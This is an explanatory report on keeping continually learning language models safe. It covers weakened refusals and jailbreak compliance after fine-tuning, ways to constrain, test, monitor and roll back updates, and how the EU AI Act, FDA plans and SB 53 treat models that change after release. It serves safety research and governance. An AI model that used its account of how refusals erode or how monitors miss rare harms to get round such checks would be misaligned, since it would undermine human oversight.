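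When the stream contained jailbreaks, training mostly strengthened whatever the model already tended to do. A Qwen model's compliance fell from 36% to 2% on one set of jailbreaks and rose from 82% to 94% on another. In both cases, its mathematics gained less from the training.

A majority vote can reward refusals, but users are unlikely to reward a model that has just refused their request. Experiments with majority votes therefore cannot replace safety tests of systems that learn from user feedback. Neither Cursor nor Dennis and colleagues report such tests.

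## How can an update be limited, checked and undone?

Bakman and colleagues proved that questioning a model before an update cannot show how it will behave afterwards, so an operator needs safeguards on the update itself. The operator can limit what training changes, test the updated model before users get it, or keep a way to undo the update. Researchers have tested some of these safeguards and only proposed others.

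### New knowledge in an unchanged file

Developers often release a model in a compressed, 4-bit form. For each weight, the file stores a code for the nearest of 16 levels, and each block of weights shares a scale that sets how large the levels are. This rounding discards each weight's exact position between levels. In-Cell Learning, a method by Liu and colleagues, stores new knowledge in these positions.

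Suppose the levels near one weight are 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and the original weight was 0.13. The compressed file stores it as 0.1. Any value between 0.05 and 0.15 rounds to 0.1, so training can move the weight to 0.14, and compressing the model again with the same scales will produce the same file.

To keep each weight inside its interval, the method computes it as

*w* = *ŵ* + *M* tanh(*su*)

where *ŵ* is the stored level, *M* is the distance to the nearer end of the interval, *s* is a fixed number and *u* is an entry in a trained low-rank matrix like LoRA's. The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so no training step can push the weight out. With a safety margin of 1% at each end of the interval, *M* in the example is 0.049. If training brings the tanh to 0.8, the weight becomes about 0.139.

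The update is a separate file, and deleting it restores the released model exactly. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the update is 0.1 to 0.4 GB, compared with 12.2 GB for the released model.

Each update leaves less room for the next, however. The example weight, now at 0.139, is only 0.01 from the end of its interval, so a second update has a fifth as much room to move it. Across whole models, each update typically left 78% to 85% of the room the previous one had. Liu and colleagues estimate that a file can absorb 2.3 to 3.4 times the learning from its first task before it is full. The operator can then compress the updated model again to restore the room, but this produces a different file, which Liu and colleagues call a major version.

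In one run, a model with 1.7 billion parameters learned six tasks in a row, with a new major version after every second task. After each task, software rounded all 1.4 billion constrained weights again, and every one matched the current file. The two major versions changed 21% and 26% of the stored codes, so the file stays the same only between major versions.

Keeping the original weights file unchanged does not stop later updates from overwriting earlier ones. In one sequence of updates, the model kept 19.3% of its performance on the first task after five more updates. Replaying material from earlier tasks, called rehearsal, raised this to 84.8%. In a model with eight billion parameters, rehearsal kept at least 92.8% of performance on every earlier task, but the model's score on a newly taught task fell by about half over the sequence.

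General abilities also declined. Over a full cycle, scores fell by 13.7 points on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of a short passage, with 8.2 of those points lost after the first task. Scores on three other tests of reasoning and general knowledge fell by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

Keeping the original weight file unchanged lets the operator recover the tested model exactly and identify what the update added. It guarantees very little about the updated model, which is the one people use. Liu and colleagues explicitly do not claim that the original test results apply to it.

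One of their failed runs shows why. Training went badly wrong, and software then moved the weights back into their intervals. Every weight passed the check, but the model's perplexity, a measure of how poorly it predicts text, was about two million, compared with below 30 for the released model.

An ordinary LoRA adapter in its own file also leaves the release unchanged, so the better argument for the intervals is that they reduce damage. Confining an adapter's changes to them reduced the harm to the model's predictions on unrelated text in all 16 runs where training had worked and the researchers measured both versions. A current drawback is that the experiments expand the updated weights to 16 or 32 bits to run them, which loses the memory savings of 4-bit storage.

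The survey *Beyond Static Models* (2026) finds that freezing the original weights and adding new parameters for each task offers some of the best trade-offs in fine-tuning, though the added parameters can still weaken the model's refusals.

### Choosing which examples to train on

An operator can also limit an update by leaving out the examples most likely to do harm. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, do this by the size of each example's gradient, which says how strongly the example pulls on the weights. Their method has three steps for each batch:

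1. Compute the loss on every example and drop those with unusually high or low losses, which leaves about 68%.
2. Compute the size of the gradient for each remaining example.
3. Train on the examples whose gradients are closest to the median, up to a fifth of the original batch.

They fine-tuned two models on 3,000 of the 15,000 harmless examples in Dolly, choosing the 3,000 in different ways. The table shows how often each model then complied with harmful requests.

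| Examples used | Qwen2.5, 7B | Llama 3.1, 8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before fine-tuning) | 2.1% | 3.2% |
| Largest gradients | 18.4% | 15.1% |
| Random | 12.7% | 9.8% |
| Closest to the median | 5.8% | 4.9% |

Many of the examples with large gradients required a very short answer, such as a category label, where the model would normally write several sentences. These examples contain nothing harmful, so a filter for dangerous content would not remove them.

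Guo and colleagues had mixed results when they selected examples by whether their gradients pointed in the same direction as those of harmful data. Bach and colleagues use only the size of the gradient, so the two findings don't conflict. Bach's method slows the loss of refusals but does not stop it. After training on four tasks in a row, a four-billion-parameter Qwen complied with 6.0% of harmful requests, compared with 16.6% without selection. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients halved the rate to 3.0%, but lowered the average task score by 1.8 points.

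The method needs no safety data, so it suits a customer who has none. It is probably a poor choice for correcting facts. A statement that contradicts what the model learned, such as Brenholt's move to Porto, is likely to have a high loss and a large gradient, so the selection might remove the examples the operator wants the model to learn.

### Repeating the safety training

A developer who still has the original safety data can mix some of it into each update. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested this by training several safety-trained models on 60,000 samples of educational material about chemistry. Compliance with harmful requests rose from about 2% to 20–60%. When the researchers added 3,000 of the original safety examples to the same training, compliance stayed at about 2%.

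Of the ways to preserve refusals discussed here, repeating safety examples has the best evidence relative to the extra data it needs, which is only 5%. The result also covers models whose developers had included the desired values in pre-training from the first token. Starting that early helped the models keep their values but did not clearly protect them against jailbreaks, so they still needed the repeated safety examples.

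An operator without the original training data could have the model generate a substitute. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* (2026) describes one way to do this, called Task-Bank Self-Replay. A frozen copy of the model from before the update generates examples for a chosen list of tasks, and the operator mixes them with the new training material. The list determines what the method protects, so an ability or a kind of refusal that nobody thought to include may still weaken.

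*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* proposes character training before each redeployment, modelled on Composer's update cycle. Jackson and colleagues do not mention character training in their account of that cycle, so Composer is not evidence that brief character training would keep a model's values stable. The chemistry experiment is more relevant, although it mixed safety examples into the update instead of adding a separate stage afterwards.

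*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) proposes continuing a model's original safety training for as long as the model is in use. During training, copies of the model debate questions such as whether an answer is true, and the outcome determines the reward. After release, the same kind of debate would assess every answer and action, and the model would be retrained on the results at regular intervals. This would keep training the model towards honest answers as it met new situations, but every answer would also require a debate. The proposal is a sketch and has not been tested in practice.

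### Repairing a finished adapter

Someone who downloads an adapter usually has neither its training data nor any safety data to add. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) introduces NeWTral, a tool for this case that changes the adapter's weights directly.

NeWTral trains a network on many pairs of adapters. One adapter in each pair was trained only on a professional subject, such as medicine or law, and the other was trained on the same subject mixed with safety examples. The network learns to turn the first kind into the second. It can then convert a new adapter in a single pass, without any text.

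Each adapter needs its own correction, because the change that makes a medical adapter safe points in an almost unrelated direction to the one that makes a legal adapter safe. A network can also make every adapter safe by turning them all into much the same one, which erases their expertise. NeWTral therefore combines a cautious network with an aggressive one, and a third component sets how much of each to use for each matrix.

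Across eight subjects and models of up to 72 billion parameters, the average success rate of harmful requests fell from 70% to 13%, and the adapters kept 88% of their specialist knowledge. The repair also worked on 12 of 14 adapters from a public collection.

Adapters trained with safety examples from the start allowed only 1.4% of harmful requests, so repair is a fallback for people who cannot retrain. A service that trains its own personal adapters every night can include safety examples in that training.

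NeWTral also needs a separate translator for each base model, and its scope excludes publishers who design an adapter to defeat it. The experiments used pre-trained models that had never learned to refuse, so they show that NeWTral can add refusals, which is not quite the same as repairing a safety-trained assistant's refusals after an update.

### Tests before and during rollout

Regression tests compare an updated model with an earlier version to find what has got worse. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) recommends running them automatically against a frozen baseline before every redeployment, and keeping the old checkpoint in case the new one fails. Cursor already does something similar to check the quality of Composer's code.

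A model can lose correct answers in an update without its average score changing. Suppose it answers 80 of 100 questions correctly both before and after the update, but 12 of the original 80 are now wrong and 12 others are right. The model has kept only 68 of its 80 correct answers, or 85%. *Self-Preservation in Language Models* reported this share, which it called retention, and found that average accuracy could hide forgetting. An operator could apply the same measure to refusals by checking whether the new version still refuses each harmful request that the old version refused.

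*Sleep-Time Training* (2026) has no such gate. It updates an agent after each day's tasks and uses the new weights the next day, without choosing among checkpoints or replaying old material. It does check the training examples. A second model writes an improved version of each attempt, runs it in a fresh copy of the environment and revises it until it passes a set of checks. This keeps faulty demonstrations out of the data, but good demonstrations can still weaken refusals, as the experiments with harmless examples showed.

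In a staged rollout, the operator gives the new version to a small share of users before everyone else. Cursor compared versions of Composer on separate groups of users, and Lyft alternated between its old and new matching systems. Both companies could measure the results quickly, by whether users kept the code and how long passengers waited. Rare harms are harder to catch this way. If a fault appears once in 100,000 conversations and the first stage covers 10,000, the fault has a 90% chance of not appearing in that stage. A user who gets help with an attack is also unlikely to report it.

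A monitor could also select which conversations a model learns from. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* suggests delaying each update until a monitor has approved the output it is based on, so that the model never trains on rejected outputs. The post predicts that this would reduce performance only slightly, but does not test that prediction.

### Logs and limits on drift

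Oxford AIGI proposes requiring operators to log what a model learned while in use. A log would help investigators find which update caused a problem, but it would not prevent a harmful update. It could become very large and sensitive, since a single Composer cycle draws on billions of tokens from users' work.

Oxford AIGI also proposes a limit on drift. The operator would measure how far the current model has drifted from its evaluated checkpoint, and a model that drifted too far would automatically go back for testing. Oxford AIGI describes these proposals as not fully developed, and the hard part is choosing what to measure.

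One way to limit an update is to cap how far each weight can move, as In-Cell Learning does before training begins. Liu and colleagues tried to calculate from these caps how much the model's predictions could change, but the usual approximation underestimated the real change by a factor of 16 for small movements and 383 for the largest. They now adjust the caps by experiment.

Measuring the outputs directly is more informative, but an average over many prompts can miss a dangerous exception. If a model answers 999 prompts as it did before and gives instructions for making a weapon on the thousandth, its average drift is very low. A large drift can also be harmless. Wu's merged adapters changed the model's activations a great deal, yet it solved more mathematics problems. Crossing a drift limit is therefore a good reason to test a model again, but staying within the limit is weak evidence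 of safety.

### Watching the features behind refusals

Oxford AIGI also suggests checking the model's internal features after every update. If researchers knew which features produce refusals, perhaps 50 of them, software could check that those features still worked. This would take much less work than trying thousands of prompts, and it might reveal damage before the model's answers changed.

Current methods describe a fixed model, and researchers do not yet have mature ways to track a feature as training changes the network around it.

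The model updated by Guo and colleagues still had its internal refusal signal, but a stronger signal for compliance outweighed it. A check for the refusal signal alone might therefore have passed a model that had stopped refusing. A useful monitor would have to compare the two signals, or test whether the refusal features still determine the answer.

### Forecasting where a model is heading

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a model changes as well as how it behaves at release. Before release, testers would put copies of the model through long series of simulated sessions, pausing the learning at intervals to measure abilities and refusals. They would use the results to train a second system to forecast how a model in service will change. If the forecasts became unreliable or indicated dangerous behaviour, a circuit breaker would pause the learning or return the model to an earlier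 state. A related design would stop a model from learning beyond the point where forecasts are reliable.

These forecasts might not hold for long if the system is chaotic, because tiny differences would then grow exponentially. If a difference between two copies doubled with every update, a difference of one part in a million would become total after 20 updates. Testers can prove that a system is chaotic by finding two copies that diverge in this way, but they can't rule out chaos by finding copies that don't, however many they test. Pacchiardi and colleagues recommend finding out how serious the problem is in learning systems already in use, such as chatbots with stored memories.

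### Taking an update back

How easily an operator can undo an update depends mainly on where it is stored.

| Action | What it removes | What the operator loses or has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Delete a cartridge or an unmerged adapter | Everything in that attachment | All the useful learning in it |
| Delete an In-Cell update | Everything since the last major version | The same, and an older file to return to a previous major version |
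| Clear a user's *Delta N-gram* patch | That user's whole memory | Every other fact the user supplied |
| Restore an earlier checkpoint | All learning since that checkpoint | Everyone's later updates, good and bad |
| Remove one person's data from shared weights | Ideally, only that person's influence | Retraining without the data, or an approximate method |

The first four actions are exact but not selective. Clearing one fact from a *Delta N-gram* patch is much harder than clearing the whole patch, because a row can blend several pieces of text. A deleted update can also come back. If Dennis and colleagues' pipeline stored a false lesson about a Python function, deleting the adapter would help only until the next night, when the pipeline would train a new one on the same lesson. Deleting the lesson itself works, because each night's adapter is trained from scratch.

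The longer a fault goes unnoticed, the more updates an operator loses by restoring an earlier checkpoint. With five new checkpoints a day, an operator who finds a fault after ten days has to discard about 50 updates. Keeping every checkpoint also takes a lot of storage. A model with a trillion weights takes up two terabytes at 16 bits per weight, so five checkpoints a day would require ten terabytes. The restored model may also develop the same fault if the operator trains it on conversations with the faulty version.

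### Removing one person's data

Suppose a shared model learns from Ana and then from Ben, and Ana later asks the operator to remove her data. Subtracting the update made from her data would not leave the model as it would have been if it had learned only from Ben.

Subtracting an earlier update from a model's weights doesn't remove its effect on later updates. For example, a model could have a single weight that starts at 0, with each training step moving it halfway towards a person's preferred value. Ana's value is 4, so the first step moves the weight to 2. Ben's is 10, so the second moves it from 2 to 6. Subtracting Ana's change of 2 leaves 4, but Ben's step alone would have moved the weight from 0 to 5. The results differ because Ben's update depended on where Ana's had left the weight. In a real model, every later update depends on all the earlier ones in the same way.

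The exact way to remove the effect of Ana's data is to return to the last checkpoint before it and repeat all the later training without it. The operator must have kept everyone else's data, and the amount of retraining grows with every later update. When a model learns from live use, even this may not produce the model that would have existed without Ana. Ben was reacting to answers from a model that had already learned from her, and a different model might have given him different answers.

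Machine unlearning aims to remove the influence of chosen data from a model using less compute than repeating the training. In January 2026, Oxford AIGI wrote that researchers did not know how to reliably remove harmful patterns from a model's weights. Training can stop a model from giving an answer, but it is difficult to show that the information is gone.

Testing a model's answers can miss information that remains in its weights. In O'Neill's experiments, forgotten facts left traces in the weights. Bakman and colleagues deliberately made fragile models, which revealed supposedly forgotten facts after one harmless training step.

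If a model keeps learning, unlearning may also have to last through later updates. According to an article in Lawfare, biases or behaviours that a developer has removed could return when the model trains on a user's conversations. The operator would then have to repeat the removal as the model changed, or at least retest whether it had lasted.

Operators can make deletion easier by dividing users into groups and training a separate adapter for each group. Suppose a service has 10,000 users in 100 groups of 100. To remove Ana's data exactly, the operator would retrain one adapter on data from the other 99 people in her group, instead of retraining a shared model on data from 9,999 people. However, each adapter would learn from far less data, and the operator would have to test 100 versions instead of one.

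## How do laws and company rules treat a model that changes after release?

A law that requires tests before a product goes on sale also needs a rule for products that change afterwards. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that takes effect in stages, has separate rules for high-risk AI systems and general-purpose models. High-risk systems are those used for purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement, while general-purpose models include large language models.

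The duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine companies that break them. The high-risk rules do not apply yet. An amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026 delayed them but left the duties for general-purpose models in place, according to the law firm Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force*. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

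### Substantial modification of a high-risk system

Under the high-risk rules, a system's provider, usually the company that develops and sells it, must put it through a conformity assessment before sale. The assessment checks the system against requirements on matters such as accuracy, data and human oversight. After a "substantial modification", the system legally counts as new and needs another assessment.

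According to *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and if it either affects the system's compliance with the Act's requirements or alters its intended purpose. A customer or other outside company that makes such a change becomes the provider of the modified system and takes on the provider's duties.

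The new assessment can skip tests on anything the change does not affect. This makes sense for a machine with separate parts, but it may save little work for a language model, because an operator cannot safely assume that an update on one subject leaves the model's other behavior unchanged. Guo and colleagues, for example, weakened a model's refusals by training it on 100 everyday instructions.

One of Schnurr's examples is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level jobs. The retailer's staff then use it to assess existing employees for promotion, feed it performance reviews, and add a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Together these changes are probably a substantial modification. Other changes are harder to classify:

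- The retailer retrains the model on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its accuracy for different groups of people.
- Staff lower the score an applicant needs for the shortlist, without changing any code or training data.
- The vendor replaces the language model inside the system with a newer one.

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish lists of changes that do and do not count as substantial modifications. The Commission's guidelines on substantial modification were still in preparation in June 2026.

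Schnurr also recommends excluding routine updates from the definition, so that companies do not avoid improving their systems for fear of a new assessment. Apple and Microsoft are among the companies that supported or advised the paper's series, and they would benefit from a narrow definition. But Schnurr suggests checking periodically whether many small updates have together become a substantial modification. If each retraining lowers the hiring system's accuracy for one group by half a percentage point, the group loses five points after ten updates, yet a provider that compares each version only with the previous one may never see a significant change. Comparing each version with the one that passed the assessment would reveal the loss.

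### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act allows for high-risk systems that keep learning. Under Article 43, a change is not a substantial modification if the provider had already determined it at the first assessment and described it in the system's technical documentation. The system's later behaviour must stay within the limits the provider assessed. A provider that describes a wide range of changes will need fewer new assessments later but has more to justify at the start.

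Article 15 also covers feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become part of its later input. The provider must design the system to remove this risk or reduce it as far as possible, and must deal with any loops that remain. Suppose the hiring system wrongly gives low scores to people who have changed careers. The retailer hires few of them, so the next year's training data contains few who succeeded in the job, and retraining strengthens the error. Providers must also monitor their systems after sale, which a recital to the Act, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes as key to dealing with risks from systems that continue to learn.

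The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already approves ranges of changes in advance for medical software. Congress gave it explicit power to do so in December 2022, and the agency completed its guidance on AI software two years later. A manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan together with the device. The plan has three parts:

1. **Description of modifications.** The manufacturer lists the specific changes it intends to make, and states whether they will happen automatically and whether every copy of the device will get the same ones.
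2. **Modification protocol.** This explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the software, test the result and release it, including the performance each new version must reach.
3. **Impact assessment.** The manufacturer weighs the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.

Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the manufacturer can make the changes it describes without a new submission for each. A change outside the plan may need one. For example, a plan for software that finds signs of disease in eye scans might allow retraining on images from new cameras if the new version misses no more cases than the old one on a fixed test set. The manufacturer could not use that plan to add diagnosis of a different disease.

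This approach suits software with a narrow task and answers that doctors can check. An assistant that learns from conversation has thousands of uses, so its developer would struggle to list its changes in advance or find one test set that covers them. The FDA advises manufacturers to include only a limited number of specific changes that they can test, which would rule out a general plan to "learn from users".

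Even a well-planned change to a model can cause problems in other systems that use its output. Schnurr describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and another vendor's program uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its program under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm program hasn't changed, but it now receives scores with a different distribution from those in its own tests and may perform worse.

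### When a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain how the Commission applies the AI Act to these models. They are not legally binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

The Commission treats the original developer and other companies differently. If the developer keeps training its own model, it is legally still the same model, however much it changes. A developer that released five checkpoints a day would therefore have one model with one continuing set of duties, including keeping its technical documentation up to date. For the most advanced models, which the Act says have "systemic risk", the developer must also assess and reduce risks continuously, with more thorough work at regular intervals and before important decisions.

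An earlier draft would have counted some of a developer's own updates as distinct models. *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, on artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the proposed limit as about 3 × 10²¹ floating-point operations (FLOP), the basic arithmetic steps in training. The final approach avoids setting an arbitrary point at which one model becomes another. How it applies to a model that changes daily, however, depends largely on what "continuous" assessment requires in practice.

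Another company that modifies the model becomes a provider only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indication, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the computing that went into training the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate that amount, it uses a third of a fixed figure instead:

- 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP if the original has systemic risk, which is a third of 10²⁵;
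- 3.3 × 10²² FLOP for any other general-purpose model, which is a third of 10²³.

A company whose modification passes the threshold must document only that modification and the new training data. If the original model has systemic risk, the company also takes on the full duties to assess and reduce that risk. The European Commission's *General FAQ* describes this change of status as exceptional, and the Commission expects most fine-tuning to fall below the threshold.

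A company can fine-tune a model through the developer's servers without ever holding the weights. The Commission says that control over the weights may then be an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If the developer counts as the modifier, the update is part of the original model's lifecycle, and the developer remains responsible for assessing it. The same reasoning would suggest that the developer is the modifier when a model updates a memory like the one in Titans, because the developer wrote the update rule and the user supplies only text.

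### Personal adapters and long runs of small updates

The guidelines include a formula for estimating training compute from hardware:

*C* = *N* × *L* × *H* × *U*

Here *N* is the number of chips, *L* the training time in seconds, *H* the chip's peak speed and *U* the share of that speed it actually reaches. Dennis and colleagues trained an overnight adapter in about 1.5 hours on one A100. With the Commission's own example figures for that chip, a peak of 3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second and 50% use, the adapter took

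1 × 5,400 × (3 × 10¹⁴) × 0.5 = 8.1 × 10¹⁷ FLOP

The guidelines approximate the original model's training compute as *C* ≈ 6*PD*, where *P* is the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens. A model with seven billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens would have used about 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, so the threshold for modifying it would be 2.1 × 10²³ FLOP. The table compares several updates with that threshold. The first row uses a high estimate of 1,000 tokens per example.

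| Update to the seven-billion-parameter model | Compute (FLOP) | Share of the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Five passes through 100 examples | 2.1 × 10¹⁶ | 0.00001% |
| One user's adapter for one night | 8.1 × 10¹⁷ | 0.0004% |
| Adapters for 10,000 users for one night | 8.1 × 10²¹ | 3.9% |
| The same adapters for 30 nights | 2.4 × 10²³ | 116% |

A single adapter is far below the threshold. One user would need about 259,000 nights of training, or 700 years, to reach it. The whole service would pass it on the 26th night, but only if all the adapters were counted together. That would be a strange way to count, because each adapter changes a separate copy of the model, and the pipeline discards the old adapter whenever it trains a new one.

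Adding updates together makes more sense when each builds on the last. Suppose a company retrains one shared copy every week, using 1% of the original compute each time. After 34 weeks, the total exceeds the Commission's threshold of one third. But the threshold applies to "the modification", and the Commission's section on modifiers does not explain whether 34 linked updates are one modification or 34. If they count separately, a company could keep changing a model this way indefinitely without becoming its provider.

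The Commission does add up the original developer's computing over a model's life. Developers are expected to track the total because a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP is presumed to have systemic risk. A developer that used 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP before release and then 10²² FLOP a day on live training would reach that threshold after 100 days. It would be consistent to add up other companies' successive updates in the same way.

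Compute is also a poor guide to whether an update has damaged safety training. The update in the first row of the table is similar in size to the training that weakened refusals in Guo and colleagues' experiment, yet it uses a ten-millionth of the threshold. Knowledge edits need very little compute too. The Commission acknowledges that compute is an imperfect measure of capability and says it may change its approach. Its threshold may be reasonable for deciding who has to write documentation, but it cannot show which updates need testing.

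A small update can still create duties under the high-risk rules, which depend on what a system is for and how it performs. A company that builds a tool for filtering job applicants on top of a general-purpose model becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it changes no weights. Schnurr points out that general-purpose systems often have no earlier conformity assessment to compare an update with, so the test for substantial modification is hard to apply to them.

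Schnurr notes that regulators could treat a staged rollout, in which a company sends some of its users to an updated version, either as research on the new version or as deployment of a modified system. The Act exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not testing in real-world conditions. It provides an authorised route for real-world tests of high-risk systems, with conditions that include a testing plan and the consent of the people involved, but no equivalent for general-purpose models.

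It is still uncertain how strictly the Commission will apply these rules. Before the Commission could fine companies, its AI Office relied mainly on technical discussions with them and expected these to continue, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*.

### California's law and the developers' own triggers

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in the developer's later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one, so an update after release can also require a report. The law largely leaves companies to decide which modifications are substantial, but large developers must publish a safety framework that explains,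 among other things, how they decide this.

Developers' earlier frameworks give examples of such triggers. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, aimed for new evaluations after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. Anthropic's 2025 policy required a new comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements. Anthropic counted in months because it had no better way to measure what those improvements added. OpenAI's 2025 framework covered small updates that caused an unexpectedly large rise in capability. It also covered changes in how people could use a model, such as allowing fine-tuning, if these made an earlier report out of date.

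Time limits ensure that small updates cannot accumulate forever without a test, but a model with five new checkpoints a day would go through about 900 in six months. OpenAI's condition depends on noticing a rise in capability, which takes some testing. These triggers also mostly concern what a model can do, so a model that has become more willing to help with an attack, but no better at planning one, might not set them off.

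### Gains that arise outside the model

Rules based on a model's weights can miss important changes even when those weights stay frozen. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains*, most of whose authors work at Google DeepMind, describes three ways a model can become more capable without further work on the base model:

- **More computing during use.** A model can write many attempts at an answer and combine them. With one such method, a four-billion-parameter Qwen performed about as well as o3-mini, a larger reasoning model from OpenAI.
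- **A better system around the model.** Google's Big Sleep gave a language model a code browser and a debugger, and it found a previously unknown security flaw in real software.
- **Access to restricted resources.** A government might combine a model with classified data or specialised equipment that the developer's testers never had.

The paper lists continual learning as another problem that may grow. It recommends monitoring models after release and adding rules for the systems built on them, the organisations that run them, the agents that act for people and the cloud services that host them.

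One objection is that the base model limits what any of these additions can achieve. Big Sleep, for instance, used a model at or near the frontier. The paper accepts that tests of the base model remain useful, but argues that cheaper additions let more people reach a dangerous level of capability. A second objection, which the paper largely accepts, is that the alternatives are not ready. Monitoring cloud customers, for example, could conflict with privacy law. Both objections are good reasons to keep testing models while developing the other measures.

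### Who is responsible for a change made through use?

Developers are an obvious target for regulation today because they understand their models best and control how those models behave. Wilf-Townsend argues that learning during use would separate that knowledge from control, because users would help determine how a model behaves but few of them could test it.

In his example, a developer takes effective steps to stop its model from discriminating by race. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the product for some time and unintentionally changes it so that it illegally discriminates against clients.

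There is a case for holding each of the agent, the developer and the software company liable, and Wilf-Townsend does not choose between them. The agent's use caused the change, but the agent did not intend it and probably could not have detected it. The developer has the most expertise, but its own version did not discriminate. The software company chose to adapt a general model to an industry with known risks of discrimination.

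The software company seems like the best party to consider first when assigning responsibility. If it decided to let the product keep learning, it could also have limited that learning and regularly tested every agent's version for discrimination. The case against the developer would be stronger if the developer had supplied a learning method that the software company couldn't inspect or turn off.

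The AI Act determines who must carry out a conformity assessment of a modified system, but that assessment does not decide who compensates the clients. It is also unclear who "makes" a substantial modification when a system's learning takes it beyond the limits in its provider's plan. The agent supplied the data, but the software company set the limits and sold a product that could exceed them.

Deliberate misuse seems easier to judge, since there is a strong argument for holding a user responsible for training a model to break the law. But Wilf-Townsend notes that such users may be hard to find or unable to pay for the harm. Liability would then do little to deter them, and courts would still have to decide how much responsibility lies with the developer that made the change possible.

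### Rules for the updating process

Wilf-Townsend expects continual learning to create pressure to monitor each user's version of a model, which could be expensive and intrusive. A regulator would need access to models that had learned from private conversations. One alternative he raises is to regulate how developers allow their models to change.

A rule could require a company that updates 10,000 personal adapters every night to get approval for the pipeline that makes them, instead of for each new adapter. The rule could specify which data the pipeline may use, how many safety examples it must mix in, which tests every adapter must pass, and when the company must restore an earlier version. Inspectors could check a sample of adapters to see whether the company follows the process and whether the process works.

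The FDA's plans and Article 43 already work on this principle for narrower systems. Applying it to general assistants would require better evidence than developers now have. A regulator that approves a process in advance relies on a prediction that the resulting changes will be safe, and the forecasting methods Pacchiardi and colleagues propose remain untested. A process can also pass every listed test and still produce a harmful change that nobody thought to test for.

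Rules about how models are updated would also mainly affect companies that host their models. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can change them on their own computer without following an approved process or recording what changed. The EU's rules could still apply to a business that uses such a model for hiring or another high-risk purpose, but a regulator would first have to learn that the modified copy exists.
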